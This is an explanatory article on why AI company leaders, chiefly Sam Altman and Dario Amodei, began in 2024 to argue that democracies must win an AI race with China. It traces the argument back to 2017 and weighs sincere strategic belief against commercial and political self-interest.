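# Why AI company leaders began to argue in 2024 that democracies must win the AI race

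## What race rhetoric is, and how leaders spoke before 2024

In 2024 the heads of several American AI companies began to argue publicly that democracies must build advanced AI before China and other autocracies do. The most prominent were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. Both are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A year earlier, both men had talked to legislators mainly about safety and regulation. Observers disagree about why the emphasis changed. Some think the two sincerely changed their minds, while others think they wanted contracts, lighter rules or favour in Washington.

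Race rhetoric is public argument that one's own country or bloc must reach advanced AI before a rival does. In one form, the democratic-versus-autocratic framing, the rivals are political systems, and speakers present a democratic lead as a moral and security need. This framing widens the appeal beyond the United States, because a listener in Paris or Seoul may well want democracies to stay ahead of dictatorships without having any particular reason to want American companies to beat Chinese ones.

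People who talk about an AI race often say the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Speakers define AGI differently, and there is no agreed test for whether someone has built it, so people could disagree about whether anyone has won the race.

Export controls are the main policy that people use race rhetoric to defend or attack. Since October 2022, US rules have limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of these chips, and only a few companies can make them, so a government that can block sales can slow a rival's AI work even if the rival's researchers are just as good.

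### Three claims in one slogan

People who call for winning the AI race usually argue that China is close, that it is trying to reach AGI first, and that whoever gets there first will gain lasting dominance. Strategists call this dominance a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could prevail over all rivals and keep that position. The usual reasoning is that a country with AGI could use it for weapons, cyber operations and building better AI, so a lead of a few months would grow instead of shrinking.

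Any of these can be true while the others are false. China might be level with the United States but pursuing something other than AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer in 2026, describes roughly this situation. It reports that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention AGI, and that Chinese officials concentrate on spreading AI applications through industry. It also acknowledges that the heads of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba talk of pursuing AGI, so the answer depends partly on whether "China" means the state or its companies. A country could also reach AGI first without becoming dominant, if others reached it three months later.

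The two claims lead to different policies. If whoever reaches AGI first keeps the lead for good, denying China chips makes sense, and Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip policy partly to that belief. If AI is more like electricity, useful to everyone and owned by no one, a country might do better by selling its technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, has described victory as a world in which everyone, including Chinese customers, uses American technology. Both camps call their goal winning the race, so a listener can't tell from that phrase alone whether a speaker wants to sell China more chips or fewer.

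### An old argument in Washington

American worry about Chinese AI took its modern shape in 2017. On 20 July that year, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a development plan for AI. According to the English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to be in step with advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was also to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

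Americans who read this as a challenge had reason to. The drafters called AI a new focus of international competition, tied it to national security and said they wanted a first-mover advantage. But they conceded that China trailed the developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Their goals covered industry, research, talent and law, but not AGI.

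Eric Schmidt described China's AI plan to a Washington audience in November 2017. He was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said China intended to catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025, and dominate the AI industries by 2030. His version was stronger than the plan, which aimed to lead the world by 2025 only in some technologies. Schmidt's own forecast, which he gave when an audience member asked, was milder. He thought the American lead would last about five more years, after which the two countries might be roughly level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States in that time.

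Listeners almost at once mistook China's plan for Schmidt's forecast. A State Department official in the room told Schmidt that he had said China would be ahead by 2020. Defense One made the same mistake, with a later date, in the title of its article *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

In a 2017 talk, Schmidt told Washington that China was close behind the United States in AI. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 pushed the United States into founding NASA. He wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for foreign scientists, including Iranians. He rejected the phrase "arms race" and warned against premature regulation. He also doubted that export limits would work, because the mathematics was widely known and AI had no equivalent of fissile material that a government could control. When asked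 about rival superintelligences, he referred the question to "the movie department". He did not describe a race to AGI or claim that the first to build it would stay ahead permanently.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument more defensively five months later. He testified to the Senate on 10 April 2018 because Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had worked with the Trump campaign, had harvested information from 87 million Facebook users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes in the law might prevent a repeat, Zuckerberg said, among other things, that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as face recognition, or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. Later in the hearing he called Chinese internet companies a "real strategic and competitive threat", according to the partial transcript in *Senator Sullivan* (Office of Senator Dan Sullivan,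 2018).

Zuckerberg's notes were blunter. Press photographers caught them open on the table, and Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quoted the reply he had ready in case a senator proposed splitting up the company: a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". He had spent years courting Beijing, giving lectures in Mandarin and going for a widely photographed jog in the smog, while the Chinese authorities continued to block his site. Quartz said only that he might be trying to stave off regulation. The notes show that somebody had prepared the China argument in advance as an answer to a threat to the business, but they don't show that Zuckerberg disbelieved it.

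Neither man had yet emphasized democracy. Schmidt did so by 2020, when *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) reported his view that a Chinese lead in AI would be a security threat. In March 2021 the idea appeared in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a fifteen-member body chaired by Schmidt. Congress had created the commission three years earlier, according to CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In the report's opening letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, which they described as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They wrote that the contest was "also a values competition", pointed to Beijing's use of AI for surveillance and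 repression, and urged the government to work with fellow democracies.

Klein, who covered the report for the *South China Morning Post*, quoted the commissioners' view that the United States could compete with China without ending collaborative research or cutting off all trade in technology. They asked for funding, including $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion to revive advanced chipmaking at home. A single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, was making the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. Chips had turned out to be AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and the commissioners also recommended tighter export controls on the equipment used to make them, a departure from Schmidt's doubts of 2017.

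Several commissioners came from the industry on which they recommended the government spend heavily. They had an interest in that spending, but they may still have been right about China. In 2024, company leaders again made arguments that matched their interests, this time with larger companies and more money involved.

### Altman and Amodei in 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Much of his opening statement, which Hendrix (2023) reproduces in full in *Transcript*, was about risk. He called government intervention critical, suggested that the United States might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain threshold of capability, and mentioned global coordination. Near the end, he said it was essential to develop powerful AI "with democratic values in mind", and that American leadership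 was therefore critical. So he was already using democratic language more than a year before his better-known statements of 2024, though only in one sentence and without naming a rival.

The senators were readier than Altman to bring up China. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, mentioned it in his opening remarks. Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese models would promote a pro-China point of view, as CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Altman said the United States should lead and do things first, "but to be effective we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), doesn't bring China into its discussion of OpenAI's mission, safety testing, privacy, disinformation or cybersecurity. Even when he explained how OpenAI guards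 its model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, he named no country as the likely thief.

On 10 June, 25 days after the hearing, he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. He said that the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher" and that China should have a key role in shaping guardrails, according to the Bloomberg report in Caixin's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). Global Times (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, quoted his praise for China's AI talent, which he linked to the need for the best minds from around the world to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

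Altman's two appearances are consistent. He asked for global coordination in both, and a person can want the United States to lead and also want China to help write the rules. But he emphasized American leadership to the senators and Chinese talent to the Beijing audience.

Amodei already spoke of securing the chip supply chain when he testified to senators in July 2023. His position changed less by 2024 than the other man's did.

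### What was new in 2024

Most of what AI company leaders argued in 2024 was old. Officials and executives had been describing China as the rival since 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg had warned about falling behind it in 2018. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had described the rivalry as a contest of values in 2021, and chip controls had been law since 2022.

In 2024 the argument came from new speakers, the people building the most advanced systems, and was about a bigger prize, AGI. Until then, they had presented AGI as a benefit to share with all of humanity and a danger to manage together. Once AGI is the prize, the three claims reinforce one another. A rival's closeness, merely uncomfortable in a contest over market share in face recognition, becomes an emergency if the rival wants AGI and the winner never has to give up the lead.

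Proponents also proposed ways to win the race. In October 2024 Amodei described what he called an entente strategy, in which democracies gain a lead in AI, deny rivals chips, and offer AI's benefits to countries that join them. Other writers called for a national AGI project, meaning a state-led or state-backed effort to build AGI, and usually compared it with the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb.

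Even this combination may have reached Washington before the executives made it public. According to Transformer, policy circles there took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would keep the lead after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If that is right, it is hard to tell whether executives convinced officials or adopted language that officials already liked.

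### Five tests for motive

An executive might take up race rhetoric because of a strategic update, meaning that new evidence or arguments changed their view of what should be done, or only because the rhetoric had become useful. Five questions help to separate these explanations, though each has a weakness.

A cause has to come before its effect, so timing can rule out some explanations. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 set off fresh calls in Washington for deregulation, but it cannot explain anything American executives said in 2024. Timing is much less useful for confirming a cause, because many things happened before July 2024.

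The audience also matters. Within a single month, Altman stressed American leadership to the Senate and Chinese talent to a Beijing audience. If a speaker warns about China only to people who favour a confrontational US policy towards it, it is fair to suspect a pitch. But honest speakers also adapt to their audience, and hosts choose the subject. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the hearing was about winning the race against China, so he could hardly have avoided the topic.

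The most informative sign that a speaker is sincere is whether they gave anything up by taking the position. Few chipmakers would endorse limits on their own sales to China without meaning it, because they would lose revenue. But an AI company that only buys chips would lose little by endorsing the same limits, and may even slow a competitor.

Variation between companies is easier to observe. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with the developers who would use those chips, wants the controls tightened. One can make the same comparison between firms that keep their models closed and firms that release open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download and run. When positions match companies' financial interests this closely, it is reasonable to suspect that those interests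 influence them. But beliefs also influence where people work. Someone who believes that AGI is close and dangerous is more likely to join Anthropic than a chipmaker, and would favour controls at either.

The last of the five is persistence, meaning whether the words lasted once the incentive changed. Altman suggested AI licensing to the Senate in 2023, but two years later he returned and warned that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down. His position had changed, but it is less clear why, because the technology, the administration and OpenAI's commercial position had all changed too.

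The tests will rarely pick out a single motive, because mixed motives are normal here. People who think AI will decide the balance of power are unusually likely to found AI companies, and they then profit when governments agree with them. Their beliefs and their financial interests support the same argument, and they may not know which is leading them to make it. A chief executive can also be sincere while the company's policy staff choose the arguments they expect to succeed in Congress.

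Public statements alone cannot settle whether a speaker is sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive who truly feared a Chinese lead would warn of it publicly 90 per cent of the time, and one who cared only about contracts would do so 80 per cent of the time. Hearing the warning would multiply the odds of sincerity by only about 1.1 (0.9 divided by 0.8). A step that costs the company a lot of money would be stronger evidence. If the sincere executive would take it 30 per cent of the time and the other 3 per cent, seeing it would multiply the odds by ten.

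An oath does little to stop witnesses from stressing concerns that suit their companies. Altman and his fellow witnesses swore to tell the truth in May 2023, but perjury law punishes false statements of fact, not selective emphasis. Private remarks are not necessarily more candid. A US official reportedly concluded that a claim about China attributed to Altman, made privately to intelligence officials in 2017, was a sales pitch.

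## Sam Altman and OpenAI's case for democratic AI

On 25 July 2024 the *Washington Post* published an article by Altman titled "Who will control the future of AI?" He based its whole argument on democratic values, which he had mentioned in one sentence near the end of his Senate testimony fourteen months earlier. He claimed that only two futures are possible, that America's lead is fragile, and that authoritarian governments would abuse a lead if they had one. He concluded that the United States should do four things.

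### Two futures and no third

*Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reported that Altman described two possible futures for AI and wrote, "There is no third option." In the one he wanted, the United States and allied countries build AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, nations or movements that don't share their values use AI to entrench themselves.

Much of the argument depends on that denial, which is easy to dispute. The two blocs might stay roughly level, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War, or they might agree on limits. AI might also concentrate power inside a democracy, in one company or agency, a danger Altman himself was stressing by 2026. Anyone who thinks one of these outcomes is likely can agree that authoritarian AI would be terrible without agreeing that democracies must race to prevent it.

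Altman may have meant, more narrowly, that no country can stay neutral because every country will end up relying on somebody's AI. That is more plausible, but it is an argument for selling American AI widely, and it would hold even if nobody were close to winning the race.

Altman also said that the United States was ahead but that continued leadership was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up and overtake it. As evidence, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China's goal, by then seven years old, of leading by 2030. Both show ambition but not how close either country was to catching up. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things* (2024) reported his warning alongside Stanford University figures, according to which the United States had invested more than $67 billion in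 AI in 2023 and China nearly $8 billion. Investment is a poor measure of how good a country's models are, and most analysts expected China's total to rise quickly. Still, the gap was eightfold, so his warning was a forecast that the United States could lose its lead rather than a description of how large the lead was.

Altman predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would hold back its medical, scientific and educational benefits to cement their power. They would also find new ways to spy on their own citizens, build cyberweapons to use abroad, and force American and other companies to share user data, according to the extracts in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*.

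Some of these harms depend on a lead in AI much more than others. A government can watch its own citizens with AI that is a year or two behind the best, and American officials had been describing Beijing's use of AI for surveillance since at least 2021. The case for staying ahead is stronger for cyberweapons, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. Altman did not explain how a lead would let a foreign government extract data from American companies. It might if those companies came to depend on foreign models, but a lead alone would not make them dependent.

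Altman came closest to claiming that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage when he quoted Putin. His case therefore doesn't depend on AGI being near or on the winner keeping its lead permanently. That makes it easier to defend, but it also gives less reason for the urgency he wanted.

### Four proposals

Altman's first proposal was that American companies should strengthen their cyberdefences and data centres to stop hackers from stealing model weights or training data, and that the government should help them do it quickly. This follows more directly from his premises than anything else in the article, because a rival that can copy a model doesn't need to develop an equally good one itself.

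On infrastructure, Altman argued that early fibre-optic cables and other broadband lines had let the United States stay at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. He said it now needed many more data centres and power plants, which would bring jobs and a new industrial base. He also wanted the country to train more AI researchers and engineers. OpenAI needed data centres whether or not China was a threat, so here the national argument and the company's interest overlap almost completely. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because a shortage of electricity would slow American AI.

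In the passage that Axios quoted, his third proposal, which he called commercial diplomacy, asks for "clarity" about how the United States would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and about which chips, training data and code companies may keep in data centres abroad. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the proposal as a call for additional export controls, but the quoted passage does not ask for any. Clear rules help a company that hopes to build overseas, even if those rules are loose. Altman added that exporting the technology meant exporting the values it upholds. He saw open models as a way to strengthen alliances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*.

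Altman's last proposal was to find new ways to set global norms that would include poorer countries. He had earlier suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that polices civilian nuclear energy. He now called that "just one potential model", as quoted by Axios. Another was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate the internet's address system. He also suggested that countries committed to safe AI pool money in a fund.

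An AI body modeled on the IAEA, which sends inspectors, could check what a company like OpenAI was doing. One modeled on ICANN, which keeps the internet's address system working and has no inspectors, might only agree on standards that laboratories then chose to follow.

Altman had not given up on cooperation. He also wrote that setting norms would mean engaging with China, which the summaries in Axios, Business Insider and Ma's report left out. But in June 2023 he had told an audience in Beijing that China should have a key role in shaping the guardrails, and a year later he presented China mainly as a country to stay ahead of, and as a party to talk to about rules that an American-led coalition would draft.

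The larger change since 2023 was in Altman's position on domestic regulation. The licensing he had suggested to the Senate that year would have bound OpenAI before almost any other company, but none of his four later proposals would have done so.

### Whom he was trying to reach

Altman told Axios the day before the article appeared that he was grateful for what the White House and Congress had begun, but that he didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He wanted state governments to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing, and conceded that this was difficult and slow.

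Altman said, "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here." The small "d" mattered because he was asking politicians of both parties for help just over three months before a presidential election. He said OpenAI would work with whoever won, and that AI was much more a national issue than a partisan one.

So he hoped to persuade officials who could supply permits, electricity and predictable trade rules. He spoke up because AI was advancing fast and governments were not keeping pace. He did not point to anything China had recently done. Someone who had changed their mind about China would normally explain why, but Altman may not have felt the need, because he had already told senators in 2023 that American leadership was critical.

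### Replies in Washington and Beijing

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress to require safe AI, responded within hours. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but dismissed the safety component as "vaporware", a term for a product that a company announces but never ships. He said Altman was asking for investments that would help his business, but for no immediate regulation, and was offering only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. A group that campaigns for binding rules would probably have objected to any article without them. But Green-Lowe was right that Altman had left them out, and the omission was conspicuous because Altman had proposed licensing a year before.

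GZERO treated the article as a request to Washington. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", an industry that the state supports because national power depends on it. Bade said every emerging technology sector was doing the same and using that claim to ask for subsidies. The Decoder thought Altman's worry about authoritarian AI reasonable but compared his proposals to a wish list for raising OpenAI's profits.

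Bade's point weakens the article as evidence but doesn't refute it. If every new industry claims to be vital to American power, the AI industry's making the same claim is little reason to believe it, though the claim may still be true.

GZERO also wondered whether the presidential race explained the timing. Kamala Harris had just replaced Joe Biden as a candidate and turned a likely Republican win into a toss-up, so Altman could no longer count on a hands-off administration and might have wanted to offer concrete proposals. This is possible, but Harris had entered the race only days before the article appeared, and Altman had probably been working on it for longer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose posts GZERO quoted, noticed that Altman had left out the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate. She also noticed that he worried about hackers stealing training data from AI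 companies, but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it.

Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of China's state newspaper Global Times, offered a financial explanation for Altman's argument on 26 July. Two days earlier The Information, an American technology outlet, had estimated that OpenAI might lose $5 billion that year and could run out of cash within twelve months. Huanqiu inferred that the company might soon have to raise money again. It attributed Altman's ideological tone to his sympathy for the Democratic Party, whose politicians he had funded since 2013. The article was commentary in state media, not a Chinese government statement, and the outlet had good reason to belittle him. A year earlier, the English edition of Global Times had quoted his praise for Chinese AI talent.

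The financial explanation is also incomplete. It isn't obvious that asking Washington for power plants and trade rules in an article would quickly attract the investors a loss-making company needs. The article might have helped indirectly, if investors thought government support would make OpenAI's spending safer.

Like Altman, other executives invoked China in their arguments that summer. In August an analyst at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, predicted that rival camps within Big Tech would all play "the China card" to lobby for the policies they preferred.

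### The private claim of 2017

Altman may have been making a much stronger version of the argument for years. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reported in May 2026 that in 2017 he told US intelligence officials China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

If the report is accurate, Altman's rhetoric in 2024 was less new than it looked. That year's public argument stood out because it combined AGI as the prize with China as the rival, and he would have made the same combination in private seven years earlier. It would then be hard to argue that the evidence of 2023 and 2024 changed his mind about China. He would instead have become more willing to state his view in a newspaper.

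The report is less useful for judging whether Altman was sincere. The plan that China published in 2017 did not mention AGI, so his claim about a crash programme went well beyond the public record, and he made it while asking for money. But people sometimes believe alarming things on thin evidence. Eric Schmidt overstated the same plan that year to an audience that included officials, and he was not asking for a contract. The official was also guessing at Altman's motive as an outsider.

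In June 2023, Altman told a Beijing conference that China should help write the rules for AI. This is harder to explain, given his earlier claim that China was secretly racing to build AGI. He may have stopped believing the claim by then, or never believed it. He may also have seen no conflict, just as the American officials who most feared Soviet missiles had good reason to negotiate over them.

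### From an argument to a product

OpenAI repeated the framing in a national security statement in October 2024 and in a policy submission to the Trump administration in March 2025. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to sell what it called "democratic AI" to governments that wanted their own version of Stargate (OpenAI, 2025). Stargate is the data-centre project OpenAI had announced that January with President Trump, Oracle and SoftBank.

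OpenAI offered to help partner countries build domestic data centres, to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and to raise a fund with them for local start-ups. In return, partners would invest in expanding Stargate. The company wanted ten such projects in the first phase, and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

The announcement also defined "democratic AI", a term the 2024 article had used loosely. OpenAI described it as AI that protects and incorporates "long-standing democratic principles", and gave examples: people's freedom to choose how they use and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and a free market with free competition. The definition does not require a partner country to hold elections. The limit on government control is the most demanding example, but OpenAI did not say who would check that a partner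 respected it. Days after the launch, The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be ‘democratic’?* found it still unclear what the word meant or how it would affect the use of the technology.

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a security document that was more explicit about who would lead. It set out three principles: extend the technological lead, build an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI", and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The company said it was already talking to the officials who oversee export controls. Sherwood News objected that the US government would in effect be approving other countries' "sovereign" AI.

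Partner countries would get data centres and a local ChatGPT, while the best systems, and some of the partners' own money, would go to the United States. Someone who agreed with Altman's 2024 article could accept this arrangement, since he had asked for an American-led coalition and this is what one might look like. It fits less well with his promise that AI's benefits would be shared and access to it would be open.

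OpenAI also applied the framing to its later needs. In June 2025, while arguing for more energy, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that China, in pursuit of an "autocratic version of AI", had approved ten new nuclear reactors the previous year. In August Altman told a small group of reporters, "I'm worried about China." He thought China could probably build inference capacity, the computing power needed to run trained models, faster than the United States. He also said export controls alone were probably not a reliable answer, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China’s next-gen AI threat* (2025), which carried CNBC's report.

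### A different rival in 2026

In 2026 Altman still contrasted free and authoritarian AI, but he increasingly used the contrast to criticize targets other than China. At that year's AI Impact Summit, he argued that concentrating advanced AI in any single company or country would make the world less safe. He again suggested an international framework like the IAEA, as Voice&Data's *Sam Altman says AI governance will shape the balance of global power* reported.

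In May OpenAI brought China back into the plan. Hours before Trump began a summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member. He, too, compared it to the IAEA. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) noted that White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

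Altman developed the idea in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks impartially, and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he said it could guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". This was a different concern from 2024, when he had warned about losing a race. As in the earlier article, though, countries would gain access to American AI by joining an American-led group. Neither version solves the problem of enforcement. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see very little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre.

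The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reported in July that Altman was making his old case again, although most of the argument it described came from the 2024 article. His emphasis was new when he spoke on the podcast *Relentless* that summer. He described the current fight as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and said that control of AI by a single company or government would be very bad, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). He also criticised people who are so afraid of AI's risks that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety, which SiliconANGLE said almost certainly referred to Amodei.

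This is the third option he had ruled out two years earlier. If an American company could bring about AI authoritarianism, a democratic lead over China isn't enough to prevent it, and the 2024 article offered no safeguard against a company doing so. The warning also applies to OpenAI, which sells access to closed models and is one of the few companies able to build frontier models.

OpenAI was hard to place on either side that July. The Next Web noted that it was missing from an industry letter defending open-weight models, but News Anyway, citing a count by Business Insider, listed it among 32 signatories, so it may have signed late. In the same week, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a petition for tools that could slow AI development if it began to escape human control. Axios judged in *AI's manifesto war* (2026) that he was trying to take both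 sides.

By October he said that he wanted the United States to lead but opposed an approach that would benefit only Americans. He doubted that restricting chips could settle the long-term rivalry, since model weights can be sent over a network. He also claimed that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. These remarks come from a Politico interview that Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) condensed for Chinese readers. If he believed OpenAI was that far ahead, he had less reason for the fear of being overtaken that runs through the 2024 article, and his gentler tone towards China is unsurprising.

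### What lasted

Altman's circumstances changed several times after July 2024, which makes it possible to test whether his position persisted. Trump returned to office and Altman courted him, OpenAI grew much larger, and by mid-2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI directly.

Altman never stopped saying that the United States should lead, that it should build much more infrastructure and that friendly countries should run on American AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) still described building democratic AI as how the company pursues its mission. But this part of the argument suited OpenAI equally well under Biden and Trump, so its persistence says little about whether it reflected belief or convenience.

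The proposals for an international body are better evidence of OpenAI's motives. Altman or OpenAI proposed one in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and in May 2026 OpenAI wanted China to be a member, even though the White House was known to dislike global governance. A company that only repeated what Washington wanted to hear would have dropped the idea in 2025. The evidence is modest, since proposing a body that may never exist carries almost no risk, and the eve of a US–China summit was a politically easy time to propose it.

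In 2024, Altman used "authoritarian" to describe governments such as those of China and Russia. By the summer of 2026, he was applying it to any company or government that might control AI alone, which observers took as an attack on OpenAI's closest competitor. He may have worried about concentrated power all along and only later realized that it could come from a company. Even so, he broadened the accusation when it had become useful against a San Francisco rival.

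Altman's position on licensing changed the most. He suggested it in 2023, left it out in 2024 and warned Congress about ill-considered regulation in 2025. According to Huxiu, in the October 2026 interview he supported limits and testing requirements for frontier models but opposed licences for models a generation or two behind. This was a partial return to his 2023 position, with rules that would apply to OpenAI first. It was a smaller concession than it would have been in 2023, because by July 2026 OpenAI had already agreed to release its next models first to partners the government approved, and the Commerce Department had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

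## Dario Amodei and Anthropic's case for a lead by democracies

Amodei made his case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, less than three months after Altman's article. He wrote mainly about the good that AI could do, especially in medicine, and set out his plan for keeping democracies ahead of autocracies in a section headed "Peace and governance". Altman had said little about how a democratic lead would make the world safer, but Amodei described both the steps and the result he hoped for.

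### The entente strategy

Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost automatically, but he saw no similar reason to expect it to favour democracy. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and it is well suited to propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats already depend on. He thought democracies would therefore have to work to bring about a good outcome themselves.

Amodei therefore wanted democracies to have "the upper hand" when powerful AI arrived, according to extracts that the writer Richard D North discusses critically in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (2025). Democracies could then stop authoritarian governments from overpowering them and, going well beyond self-defence, set terms that prevented human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

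Amodei used "powerful AI" to mean a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A few months later he explained the phrase to ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology. He asked listeners to imagine a new country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel prizewinner in every field, and to consider how it would affect national power. If the leading companies are building AI like this, whoever has it first would suddenly gain something like a large and very capable ally.

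In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies first gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, builds ever larger systems as fast as it can, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits for countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and take the same deal than to fight a superior enemy.

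Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) had already applied that model to AI in July, suggesting that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in a similar way. The name "entente" was also in use at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, according to the physicist Max Tegmark. In December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defensive coalition and urged the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its co-authors included Eric Schmidt and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Amodei was therefore giving a chief executive's backing to an idea that policy researchers were developing at the same time.

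Amodei hoped that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one. At best, the result would be what he called an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when many people in the West came to believe for a few years that liberal democracy had permanently won. Democracies could also use better AI to win the "information war" by offering services that autocracies lacked the skill to block. He thought there was a good chance that free information would undermine authoritarian rule. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the coalition wanted to weaken the Chinese government as well as deter it.

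### What the strategy takes for granted

For the plan to work as described, all of these things have to be true:

- Powerful AI arrives soon, and it changes military power so much that a lead in it outweighs other kinds of strength.
- Chips largely decide who leads, and democracies can keep enough of them away from rivals for long enough.
- The companies building the systems stay in control of them while scaling quickly.
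- The coalition holds together, and its members remain democracies even with much better tools for surveillance and force.
- Rivals who fall behind accept the offer, and don't fight, steal the technology or build their own.

The weakest assumption is that rivals will accept the offer. They have little reason to accept until the coalition's lead is overwhelming, and if they see such a lead coming, they have a strong reason to act first. They could steal model weights. China could also threaten the supply of chips from Taiwan, which would hurt the coalition more than it would hurt a country already cut off from them. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. North calls Atoms for Peace a damp squib because nuclear science spread into medicine but the military stand-off continued.

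North also argues that bad actors can do a lot of harm with primitive AI, just as a dirty bomb in a suitcase can do terrible damage without a missile. Authoritarian governments already control the airwaves and the phones, so he sees no obvious way for better Western AI to reach their citizens. This is a good objection to the hope that better AI will free people who live under autocracies. It is a weak objection to the military argument, because defending a country against a much stronger attacker is a different problem from getting past a censor.

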